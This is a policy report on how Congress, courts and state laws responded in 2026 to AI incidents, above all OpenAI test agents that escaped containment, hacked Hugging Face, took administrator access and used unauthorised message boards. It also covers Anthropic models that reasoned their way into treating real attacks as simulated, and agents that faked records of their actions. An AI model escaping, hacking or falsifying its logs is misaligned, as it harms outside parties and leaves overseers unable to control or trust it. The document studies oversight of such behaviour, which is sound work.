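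On 10 August, Casar, Doris Matsui of California and 27 other House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, many in several parts, and asked for replies by 24 August. The third question in the letter, published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), was whether the same versions of the models were "deployed internally for other purposes", and if so, which. The answer matters because a model that had just escaped from a test could still have been writing code inside the company, perhaps for its own successor, without any customer seeing it. The lawmakers also asked OpenAI to name each model, count the times in the past year that an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised limits, and list the company systems through which such a model could influence the training of a future one.

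A parallel letter to Amodei, also from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), had 22 signatories and 17 questions, the second of which was the same question about internal use. In the most searching question, Casar and his colleagues challenged Anthropic's explanation that the breaches were not a failure of alignment, because the models had believed the internet was simulated. Anthropic inferred this belief from the models' written reasoning. They noted that Anthropic's own research had found that written reasoning often leaves out what drives a model's behaviour, and asked whether the company had tested the claim in any other way. Members need technically capable staff or good outside advice to ask questions like this.

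Anthropic replied on time, and OpenAI replied a week late, on 31 August. Casar (2026) found OpenAI's response insufficient and listed nine questions it had not answered, including how often its models had reached the internet without permission, how it had classified the models' dangers, and how often its internal models had exceeded their limits. OpenAI had withheld the logs of the attack and referred him to its published reports. It told the two Democrats that it was building "automated shutdown capabilities", but The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) noted that the company had already described this work in public. For now, an alert summons staff, who pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

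Casar's nine complaints did not include the question about internal use. OpenAI may have answered it, or Casar may have left it out, since he presented the list as a selection. Part of the answer was already public. Altman had said that the company had deactivated the prototype, and Casar wrote to Anthropic that OpenAI had "quarantined" the model. Outsiders cannot confirm either statement.

Anthropic's position was less clear. Casar first asked the company whether it was using the same models for other purposes. Three weeks later, the status of the internal research model involved in one of the breaches was still unclear to him, and he asked about it in a second letter (Casar, 2026). In that letter he also complained that Anthropic had ignored his question about how often internally deployed models had broken out of their limits.

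In its reply, Anthropic also told Casar that Mythos 5 had correctly worked out that publishing a piece of malicious software would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, and had then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". For a lawmaker, this is more worrying than a simple mistake about the internet connection, because the model had considered the right answer and then reasoned its way to the wrong one. Anthropic mentioned follow-up experiments on what the models had believed, but gave few results.

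Perhaps the most revealing part of OpenAI's reply was a footnote that mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" without describing or counting them. Four days later, Reuters reported on the German website, which the agents had begun using in May. If the footnote referred partly to the website, OpenAI had answered Casar truthfully while telling him almost nothing. A careful reader could have treated the footnote as a lead, but Casar had no power to make the company explain it. He gave both companies until 15 September to answer in full.

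Casar and 18 colleagues had also written to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, asking for open hearings where the leading chief executives would testify under oath. Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) told him that Congress had "completely failed" to respond to the threats from AI. Johnson's party chaired every committee that could have held such a hearing. By early September the request had produced no results, and a congressional aide told Irwin that it had vanished "into the August recess void".

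### Hawley's inquiry

Hawley chairs the Senate subcommittee on disaster management and can call hearings, which gives companies a reason to answer his letters. On 9 September he opened an investigation of OpenAI with a six-page letter to Altman that asked 16 questions and requested, without a subpoena, a wide range of internal documents by 1 October. He had used the same method a year earlier, after a hearing on harm to children, when he asked OpenAI and four other companies for their communications about chatbot policies (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025).

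Hawley's main charge was that OpenAI had known about its agents' behaviour and continued the tests. International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026) quotes the details. By May, OpenAI knew that agents were using unauthorised message boards. In late June, the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems. In early July, OpenAI's leaders rebuilt the compromised server and approved restarting the tests "without understanding what the agents were doing", which Hawley called reckless.

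Much of this came from OpenAI's own published investigation, which Hawley said he was responding to, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). His letter therefore did more to publicize the facts than to uncover them, but he also noticed what was missing. OpenAI had removed many details about the unnamed model from its report, and Hawley wrote that the outside researchers had been unable to query it. METR had not examined how OpenAI handled the incident internally, so no independent party had established when the company first knew about it.

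Accounts differ on what period METR could review. Casar wrote that its researchers could investigate only 26 June to 13 July, while Richard Blumenthal, citing The New York Times, wrote that OpenAI had given METR data on a single week. MeriTalk reports that METR looked mainly at 7 to 13 July. By all three accounts, the review did not cover the German website or most of the earlier message boards.

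Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman on the same day as Hawley. He asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment, and asked why the company had not disclosed the use of other websites. He quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that internally, "related incidents have been happening for a while". Although he sat on a subcommittee that had already held public hearings on AI, his information about the company came mostly from sources open to anyone online. His footnotes cite press reports, researchers' posts on social media and a discussion on a forum for programmers.

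Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called on Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information that would let them assess the safety of OpenAI's models. This is arguably the most practical of the three approaches for a warning about a hidden model, since an agency has specialists who could interpret the records. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans responded to the senators' inquiries by pointing to the report the company had already published, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

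Hawley held his hearing on 30 September, a day before the documents were due, so unless OpenAI had sent them early, the senators had to question the witnesses without them. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported that Altman declined Hawley's invitation. The witnesses were Kokotajlo, METR president Chris Painter, and Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm.

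Painter had the best evidence, because his colleagues had been inside OpenAI. In his written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) stressed that policymakers needed reliable information about what people had observed from AI systems. He told the senators that agents could now finish tasks that take human experts days, and that companies use AI to supervise AI because agents do too much, too quickly, for people to check in detail. He urged companies and the government to publish more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work and when agents misbehave. METR had already published its main findings in August, so a senator who had read them would have learned little new about the attack.

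Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI two years earlier, told the subcommittee that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to build superintelligence by automating AI research, according to the text of his opening remarks, which he published two days later (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He put the chance that they would automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. The companies would then have swarms of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face, he said, and the humans in charge would be like a board of directors whose company consisted entirely of AI systems. They would depend on the AI's own explanations to understand what was happening.

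Kokotajlo warned that AI models, which already recognise tests and show less of their reasoning, are becoming so good at hacking that they might hide evidence of what they had done. If he is right, a company might honestly deny having a dangerous system, and a subpoena would produce inaccurate records. Lawmakers would need outside experts with access to the system as well as the records.

Kokotajlo also complained that METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents. He compared this to visiting Jurassic Park to look into a worker's death and being forbidden to ask about the other dinosaurs that had escaped. He recommended much more transparency and moving computing power away from AI research. He said that, by recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and that cutting this to 10%, for example, would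 slow the race considerably.

The second proposal would let lawmakers measure how a company divides its computing power between research and customers. That division would show whether the company was slowing down, and a large unexplained share for research would be a reason to look for a hidden project. But the estimates Kokotajlo used come from outside the companies, and he gave the subcommittee no evidence about a particular unreleased model. His forecast is a serious opinion, but the senators could have heard it without a hearing.

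Much of the discussion was about who should pay when AI causes damage. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Hawley used the hearing to promote a liability bill he was preparing. Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026) said that several senators supported Painter's call for more public reporting, but that the session ended without agreement on next steps.

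The hearing produced few new facts about OpenAI. It mainly put three critics' views on the public record and showed that Altman would not come voluntarily. The documents Hawley requested would be more valuable, because his request covered the company's internal procedures as well as the attack, and a false reply to his subcommittee could be a crime. If a company delays or sends only what it has already published, the chair's next step is a subpoena. Casar, who had been asking similar questions since August, did not have that option.

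### Courts, city councils and other parliaments

Like Congress, state attorneys general can demand records from AI companies. They can usually do so while they decide whether to sue, and they don't need a vote. On 4 August, a group of them sent OpenAI the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), which accused the company of possible violations of state and federal law, including consumer-protection law. Because attorneys general look for broken laws, they might not be interested in a model that is secret but legal.

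Private lawsuits can also force a company to disclose internal information. The day before Hawley's hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face attack, seeking a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". If the case survives the early stages, the group's lawyers will be able to request internal documents and question OpenAI staff under oath, which no member of Congress had managed by the time of the hearing. Judges often keep such material confidential, though, so lawmakers might have to ask the court or the parties for it.

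On 5 October, New York City's council heard public testimony from Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic the month before and had previously worked at OpenAI. Hawley's subcommittee had not questioned him, and none of the witnesses in Washington had worked inside a frontier developer so recently. According to The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower*, Coxon testified that companies don't know how to stop models from developing goals of their own, that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on its current path, and that the field might need a slowdown.

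Most of this repeated what Coxon had posted when he resigned. Council members could have asked him which unreleased models he had worked with and what he had seen them do, though he might have refused because of his duty of confidentiality. The city's charter allows council committees to require testimony and documents, but the council deals with city affairs, and a company could argue that these don't include a training run in California. A city hearing can give an insider a public platform sooner than Congress can, but it is a poor way to obtain a company's records.

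Australia's Parliament held a hearing on 6 October about a breach of the portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Parliament's rules give opposition politicians more power than their American counterparts have. Senators from outside the government usually chair Australian Senate inquiries, and committees can summon witnesses. In 2024, Nick McKim of the Greens, a small party, chaired an inquiry into supermarket prices and warned the head of Woolworths that he could be held in contempt for avoiding a question. A member in Casar's position might therefore have been able to demand an answer from OpenAI. But a company in contempt can be fined at most A$25,000, a trivial sum for an AI developer, and a summons is of little use against executives who stay in California. The committee would probably have to question local staff, who would know the least about a hidden model.

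A British committee once obtained internal papers from a company based abroad. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg refused to appear before a House of Commons inquiry into disinformation. That November, its chair, Damian Collins, learned that an American businessman whose company was suing Facebook was in London with a set of Facebook's internal papers, which his lawyers had obtained through the lawsuit. Collins sent an official to the man's hotel with an order to hand them over, and published about 250 pages in December, although a Californian court had sealed them. Collins was lucky that the man had the papers with him in London, and that the hard part, getting them out of Facebook, had already been done through the lawsuit.

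## Obstacles in the US Congress, autumn 2026

The warning that drew the strongest reaction from Congress in 2026 came from Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who later testified to New York's city council. He was an insider asking lawmakers to act largely on his word, so although he did not claim that any company was hiding AGI, their reaction is the best available evidence of how Congress would treat someone who did. Members proposed at least seven different responses within days, but the House left for the election campaign without passing any of them.

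### From the resignation to the recess

Coxon announced his resignation on X on Tuesday 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic. According to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, he wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and he gave up his equity in Anthropic by leaving. He also accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race to build self-improving systems.

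Colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed him under their own names. The Indian Express reported that Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks wrote that human extinction could happen "in the next few years". By Thursday, two researchers who had recently moved to METR had also raised concerns. One of them, Josh Engels, formerly of Google DeepMind, told NBC that there were "no adults in the room".

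Most of the proposals came on Wednesday 9 September. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress on AI. Ro Khanna wanted a federal agency for AI like those for nuclear energy and aviation. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee, and Senator Chris Van Hollen called for urgent talks with China on safety testing. Sanders and Casar said they would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Ted Lieu promoted an existing bill to make developers keep a "kill switch". Even Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, said on television, "This is scary stuff". He pointed to a bipartisan bill on catastrophic risks that Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was writing.

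The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* described the reaction as broader than the response to earlier warnings from staff at the two companies, because it included lawmakers who seldom press for AI rules. Democrats led the reaction, and a smaller number of Republicans joined them. Solender wrote that Congress was at the "concepts of a plan" stage and that House and Senate leaders showed little urgency.

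President Trump told reporters on Thursday 10 September that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction. On Saturday, Amodei published an essay urging companies to make their models more capable at a slower pace, and within hours Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed. On Sunday, Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that lawmakers should not panic. The same day, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said lawmakers needed to "act urgently", according to ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026). On Monday, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

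Ten House members, seven Democrats and three Republicans, wrote to Johnson and Jeffries on Tuesday 15 September asking for immediate legislation on AI oversight, security and transparency. They warned that Congress "may not receive another warning shot". The House had scheduled four legislative days that week and no more before the election on 3 November. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reported that Johnson then cancelled Thursday's votes, so the recess began a day early. The House sat for only three days between Coxon's post and the recess.

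### The calendar and the election

A legislature cannot pass a law on an unfamiliar subject in three days, and members of Congress also had little to vote on. On the day Congress returned, the Straits Times noted that nobody had published the text of the Senate's main bipartisan proposal. Two weeks later, talks on the proposal had stalled.

The approaching election also gave Democrats a reason to wait. If they won, they could write the rules themselves without having to bargain for Johnson's approval. Representative Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, told Axios that AI should be "one of our top priorities in the next Congress". Greg Landsman of Ohio called regulating AI "so straightforward" compared with fixing the national debt. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate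 seats to their 44. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice.

Waiting for the new Congress to start on 3 January 2027 meant a delay of 117 days from Coxon's post. That is normal for most legislation but long for a hidden model, because a company could build a system and start using it to design the next one while members waited for the power to ask about it.

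The calendar hinders investigations less than it hinders bills. A committee can question a witness without a floor vote, and Hawley held his hearing on OpenAI on 30 September, two weeks after the House had left. The members keenest to investigate were Democrats without subpoena power, so the election held them back more than the recess did. That obstacle disappears in January, but only temporarily. In a letter to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, Hickenlooper (2026), a Colorado Democrat, called the time before the next presidential election a "two-year audition", and campaigning will take up much of the second year.

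### Leaders who control the agenda

The Speaker largely decides what the House votes on. In the week after Coxon's warning, the only AI-related bill that Speaker Johnson was known to be planning to bring to the floor dealt narrowly with data centres. He also proposed that Congress meet with the leading AI executives, and told CNN that he had raised the idea with Trump.

Luna's request shows that members have few ways around a reluctant leader. Under the Constitution, only the president can call a special session, and Trump saw no emergency. Johnson could have kept the House in Washington or called it back, but he refused to consider emergency action. Ordinary members can force a vote if 218 of them sign a discharge petition, but only after a bill has spent 30 legislative days in committee, and the House had three.

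The leadership changes in January. Jeffries, whom House Democrats nominated for Speaker by 251 votes to 11, has promised to make AI a priority. In the Senate, Schumer beat Van Hollen on 1 December in a secret ballot for the Democratic leadership. IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026) reported that Van Hollen had promised to pursue basic safety legislation in his first 100 days and wanted companies to be liable for risks from models they never mean to release. Schumer's spokeswoman said only that he was preparing an "ambitious AI agenda" with the incoming committee chairs. Senators had many other reasons for their choice, so the result is not a verdict on AI policy, but they did pass over the candidate who had made a specific promise about unreleased models.

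A Democratic majority leader does not guarantee a vote. Van Hollen's own example was the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, an antitrust bill on large technology platforms. It had support from both parties in 2022, when Schumer was majority leader, but never reached the Senate floor. Hickok and Rotenberg make a similar point about the AI bills that stalled in 2023 and 2024, also under Schumer.

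Van Hollen backed a rule change proposed by Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Montana Republican. Under the change, bipartisan bills approved by a committee would get a quick floor vote but would need two-thirds of the Senate to pass. That threshold is hard to reach, but a bill that met it would also have enough Senate support to override a presidential veto.

Trump can still veto any AI bill that Congress passes. To override him, Democrats would need as many as 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, assuming that every Democrat voted with them. They would need four Republicans just to overcome a filibuster, the Senate procedure that lets a minority block most bills. A committee chair could still issue a subpoena, which needs neither the president's signature nor a Republican vote. Party leaders become important to an investigation only if a company refuses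 to comply and the matter goes to a contempt vote.

### The race with China

Johnson mainly argued that an emergency session to regulate AI would make the United States "lose the race to China", which he called a threat to every American. Trump said that the country was ahead "by a pretty good period" and would be in a very bad position if it lost that lead. His government had also pressed the G20, a group of large economies, that month to take a hands-off approach to AI.

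The argument has some force against laws that slow companies down. American restrictions don't bind Chinese laboratories, and if Amodei, Altman and Musk agreed to slow frontier development, they would have no assurance that their Chinese rivals would do the same. Van Hollen called for talks with Beijing to try to address this problem. If both countries accepted the same testing rules, neither would fall behind the other by following them.

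The argument about competition with China has much less force against finding out what a company has built. A hearing, document request or private inspection takes some staff time and hardly any computing power. Secrets could still leak to a rival, but committees can reduce that risk by hearing evidence behind closed doors. Johnson and Trump were answering people who wanted to regulate or pause AI, so they did not have to explain why China would gain if a committee asked OpenAI for a list of its models.

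The argument could become stronger if a warning about secret AGI turned out to be true. Someone who believes that the country's safety depends on its lead would probably see the hidden system as that lead, and could think it even more important to leave the company alone. In that case, proof that a company had AGI would not persuade Johnson's side to act unless it came with evidence that the company could not control the system or that its executives planned to misuse it.

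On 14 September, Trump also argued that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. This is fairly persuasive for an incident such as the attack on Hugging Face, because hacking is already a crime, but unconvincing for a model that has harmed nobody, because no federal law authorises an agency to search a company for one. His position was less settled than his posts suggested, since he had previously said that he favoured kill switches and other steps to keep AI safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

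### Committees and their territory

Several congressional committees have jurisdiction over parts of AI policy. AI affects national security, employment, energy and consumer protection, and a different committee handles each subject. Members who want a single committee on AI have to persuade the chairs of the existing ones to share power.

The week before Coxon's post, Lieu and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, had met Jeffries to discuss a select committee for the House. Gallego then asked for one in the Senate. His letter to the Senate's leaders proposed a very broad remit, including hearings on national security, workers, children, elections, infrastructure and energy, according to the Office of Sen. Gallego. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, joined him on 29 September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Hickenlooper backed the idea on 19 November,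 writing that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and that a select committee with enough power and resources could complement other committees. Van Hollen preferred a joint committee, with members from both chambers, and said that it would not take over anyone's power to write laws.

*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (Center for American Progress, 2026) tied the proposal for such a committee to the automation of AI research. This version of the proposal is the closest to the subject of secret AGI, because automated research happens inside companies and may produce nothing the public can see.

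The resistance to a select committee on AI came from legislators who would lose influence. Cruz said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Senate Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics, and Sanders, who is expected to chair the committee on health and labour, did not endorse the idea either. Lau and colleagues cite a November report by Semafor that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a select committee to protect their jurisdictions. Zoe Lofgren, who is set to lead the House Science Committee, has her own plans for AI, which she named as one of the committee's three legislative priorities in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*.

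In September, most of Solender's sources thought the House proposal was widely supported and had a decent chance. As recently as October, Jeffries declined to rule it out. Schumer has not said where he stands, and AP reported on 4 December that lawmakers still had not decided whether to create a new Senate committee. The November victory made the question a practical one, but it also gave more Democrats committee chairmanships to protect.

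The House has settled this kind of dispute before. In 2007 Speaker Nancy Pelosi created a select committee on climate change over the objections of John Dingell, who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee. Under their compromise, the new committee could hold hearings and investigate but not write legislation. In 2008 its members voted to subpoena climate documents that the Environmental Protection Agency had refused to hand over. A similar bargain on AI would prevent the select committee from advancing a safety bill, but someone with a warning about a hidden model needs investigators more than a bill.

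Divided committee jurisdiction is a greater obstacle to checking a secret than to passing a law. Party leaders can combine parts of a bill written by several committees, but evidence is harder to combine. The intelligence committees receive classified reports that they cannot share with colleagues, while the commerce committees oversee the department that tests AI models, and the homeland security committees hear about cyberattacks. In late November, Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, complained that the chairman had kept the committee out of private interviews with Nvidia's chief executive and general counsel. He said the committee's regular intelligence briefings made it uniquely able to ask how advanced chips had reached China, according to the tracker kept by Hendrix and Jackson.

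### Expertise

Johnson told CNN that Congress is "obviously less qualified" to write AI rules than the people building the technology, and that any regulation had to be a partnership with the companies, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. He was right about the gap in knowledge. The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on such questions from 1972 until 1995, when a new Republican majority stopped funding it. The GAO has had a science and technology team since 2019, and the Congressional Research Service writes briefings for members, but neither can make a company open its systems. A few members have relevant training. Jay Obernolte has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, Foster is a physicist, and Lieu studied computer science.

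Few offices can specialise, though. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender that it would be "a waste" for the committee's staff to learn about AI in depth when a select committee could do the work. That division of labour is sensible if the select committee exists, but until it does, the remark suggests that some of the people best placed to question a company are waiting for others to learn how to do it.

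Coxon's post may have reached members of Congress whom more technical evidence had not reached. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, said it was the first time most politicians had "actually heard from a researcher". Researchers, including former OpenAI staff in 2024, had testified to Congress before, but normally only members of the relevant committees would have been in the room.

A lack of expertise makes it harder to write any AI law, because a badly defined term can exempt the models that matter or burden others needlessly. But a physicist in Congress could not confirm a claim that a company is hiding AGI any more easily than a lawyer could, since neither has access to the model. A coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which campaigns for AI regulation, complained in its letter to the Senate on 16 September that neither lawmakers nor the public had "any meaningful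 insight" into what unreleased models could do. Technical knowledge does help members choose what to ask for and recognise an evasive answer, as Casar's questions about written reasoning showed.

Johnson's partnership also looks worse when the subject is concealment. A company's engineers are obvious people to consult about how a safety test should work, but the company cannot be the main adviser on whether it has told Congress the truth.

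### Suspicion of extreme predictions

That senior Democrat, who asked not to be named, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Trump went further and called the fears about AI a hoax. Cruz and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, questioned Coxon's motives by sharing posts about whether he had coordinated with nonprofits that warn about AI and donate to liberal causes. Taylor Budowich, who runs an advocacy group that supports Trump's AI agenda, dismissed calls for government regulation as "naked political activism". Coxon said the decision to leave was his own.

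Some scepticism was reasonable. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is a personal judgement that nobody can test, and Coxon's deadline at the end of the decade is a forecast. But Coxon's main statement was about what AI developers believe, and colleagues confirmed it. A financial motive is also unlikely, because he had given up his shares just as Anthropic was preparing a stock market listing that some investors thought could value it at $2 trillion. Any coordination with campaigners would be worth knowing about, but it would not make his statement false.

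Cruz's behaviour that week suggests that legislators can distrust the person giving a warning and still act. He shared the posts about Coxon while saying he hoped to make progress with Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic risks. The ten House members who wrote to Johnson and Jeffries based their case on evidence that did not depend on Coxon. They cited the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed, and METR and Redwood Research's finding that OpenAI's agents had faked records of their actions. They also noted that OpenAI had not known for about a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face. Three Republicans signed, as did Lieu, who two years earlier had wanted a specific harm before he would support a law.

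Doubt about the source's credibility is the most serious obstacle for warnings about secret AGI. When a lawmaker can check a claim, the reputation of the person who brought it soon stops mattering. But a lawmaker may have only the source's credibility by which to judge a claim about a hidden model, and saying "this company has secretly built AGI" tends to damage that credibility. An insider would probably do better to tell a sceptical member what they saw a named model do, on what date, and who else was there, and to leave the word AGI and any estimate of extinction risk until later.

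### Campaign money

Industry political groups were spending tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 elections, according to Hindustan Times. The best-known, Leading the Future, is a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. It started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from investors and executives. AI companies also paid for lobbyists, advertisements and events in Washington, and some that publicly welcomed oversight privately warned against rules they considered too burdensome.

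The money had less effect on the election than the totals suggest. The groups generally backed candidates in one-sided races, where the favourite would probably have won anyway, and their spending sometimes cancelled out. Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* reports an estimate that AI came up in about 40% of congressional races, and the party that had campaigned for stronger rules won both chambers. Spending in safe seats may still buy goodwill among members who will serve for years and, in some cases, chair committees.

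In a letter two days after the election, more than 50 advocacy groups asked Schumer and Jeffries to give key committee chairs only to lawmakers who refuse money from technology super PACs, reject voluntary industry pledges, and oppose federal laws that would override stronger state ones. Neither leader had commented when Bolden wrote about the letter. The groups have an agenda too, and applying their test strictly would exclude experienced members along with compromised ones.

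Jeffries received $150,000 from executives at Anduril, which makes AI weapons, and $44,300 from an executive at the surveillance company Palantir, according to Truthout's *Jeffries Staffer Created AI Program to Monitor Communications of Democratic Caucus Members*. Neither company is a frontier developer, and the sums are small for a party leader who raises money for colleagues across the country, so the money doesn't show that he would protect OpenAI or Anthropic.

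Anthropic's donations to Democrats complicate their response to warnings from Anthropic insiders, because they may appear to be serving a donor whether they repeat a warning or keep quiet about it. A member of Jeffries's staff had used Anthropic's model Claude to build a program that analysed more than 100,000 social media posts, mostly by House members and journalists. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) describes a memo that the program generated in September, after Coxon's resignation. The memo recommended "hearings/oversight" on AI rather than a bill, and suggested that Jeffries avoid echoing Coxon because Anthropic had donated to Democrats. Jeffries's office said that he did not know about the program and never used its material, so the memo is not evidence of his thinking.

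Campaign money can weaken any AI bill, since companies threatened by the bill have a reason to spend against it. A warning about a hidden model would usually concern one company, whose rivals would gain from a congressional investigation. If the companies' political groups already oppose each other, a member who wanted to pursue the claim might find support within the industry, but would then have to ask whether the warning came from a competitor.

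### The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

On 19 November, George Whitesides, a California Democrat, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. A caucus is a voluntary group of members with a shared interest. In September, Moran had called for AI to "flourish" and asked for prudent policymaking instead of urgent action. His role suggests that the group can attract members whom Coxon's language had not moved. Eight of the 29 founding members, counting the three co-chairs, were Republicans. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, thought the Republican share notable because the White House opposes regulating AI.

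The caucus plans to write and endorse bills, but its promise to respond quickly to incidents is the most relevant to a warning about secret AGI. After a significant incident "or developments", it will bring together AI developers, technical experts and government officials to brief members and their staff, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026). Lau and colleagues add that it will draw on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to work out what caused an incident. In September, members had to find out for themselves whom to believe, and senators attended Sanders's private session eight days after Coxon's post. A standing list of experts and regular meetings could shorten that delay.

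The caucus also slightly eases the dispute over jurisdiction, because it gives members outside the relevant committees a way to contribute. Its members include Himes, Lofgren, Lieu, Obernolte and Casar. If an insider approached one of them, that member could quickly ask colleagues from several committees and both parties whether the account matched anything they had heard, though Himes could not share classified information with the others.

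The caucus cannot issue a subpoena or hold an official hearing, so a company can decline its invitation or send someone who knows little. It is also designed around incidents, and a hidden model that works as intended may never cause one. Members would have to treat an unproven claim about such a model as a "development" worth a meeting, and the developer whose conduct was in question would be among the first people they invited.

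## Laws and bills on disclosing unreleased models

Members of the new AI caucus can discuss a hidden model only if somebody tells them about it. A law requiring companies to report on their internal models would get them this information on a fixed date, without relying on engineers to risk their careers or executives to volunteer it.

A reporting duty would also make a model harder to keep secret. At present, an American company that never mentions its best model to Congress usually breaks no law. If the law required a report, a company hiding a model would have to omit it from a document that several employees had helped to prepare. Each of them would know about a violation, and could report it with more legal protection than someone who now warns about a model that breaks no law. Companies could still file false reports, or truthful ones too general to reveal much.

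### California

SB 53 places its strictest duties on large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. Each must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, the framework must cover the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must also review its risk assessments before it releases a model or decides to use one "extensively" inside the company.

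The public learns little about unreleased models from California's SB 53. The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a company does not have to publish a transparency report on a new model until it releases the model. The main document covering internal use is a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, which the company sends to California's Office of Emergency Services. Companies normally send this summary every three months, though they can propose another reasonable schedule.

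Three months is fairly quick, so a state official could hear about a worrying internal model before the public did. But the law requires a summary of the risk, and a company can describe a risk without saying much about the model. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice specifies which facts about internal models a company should disclose.

Frontier developers of any size must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and say whether it involved internal use. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains that under the state laws an incident generally must cause actual harm to count, except when a model deceives its developer to evade controls. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report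 it under SB 53 may have depended on whether the agents' behaviour counted as deception and whether the test was meant to provoke it.

California's attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the state Legislature, the governor or the federal government, but they don't have to. This permission appears in the part of the law about incidents, so it may not cover the quarterly summaries. From 2027 the office must also send the Legislature a yearly report on incidents, but only with combined and anonymous information, so the report might show that several companies had lost control of a model but not which ones. Members of Congress have no right to any of these documents, although they could ask the state officials to share them.

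### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, repeats much of California's SB 53. Large developers will have to send confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53.

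New York also requires large developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew the registration every two years. California has no register and relies on officials to work out which companies the law covers. New York's register lists companies but not the models each one has.

The act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A company would probably have to include its best model if its engineers in Manhattan used it, but might not if it confined the model to a few teams in San Francisco. The new office may share reports with other government bodies, so state legislators who wanted to see one would have to argue that they count as such a body.

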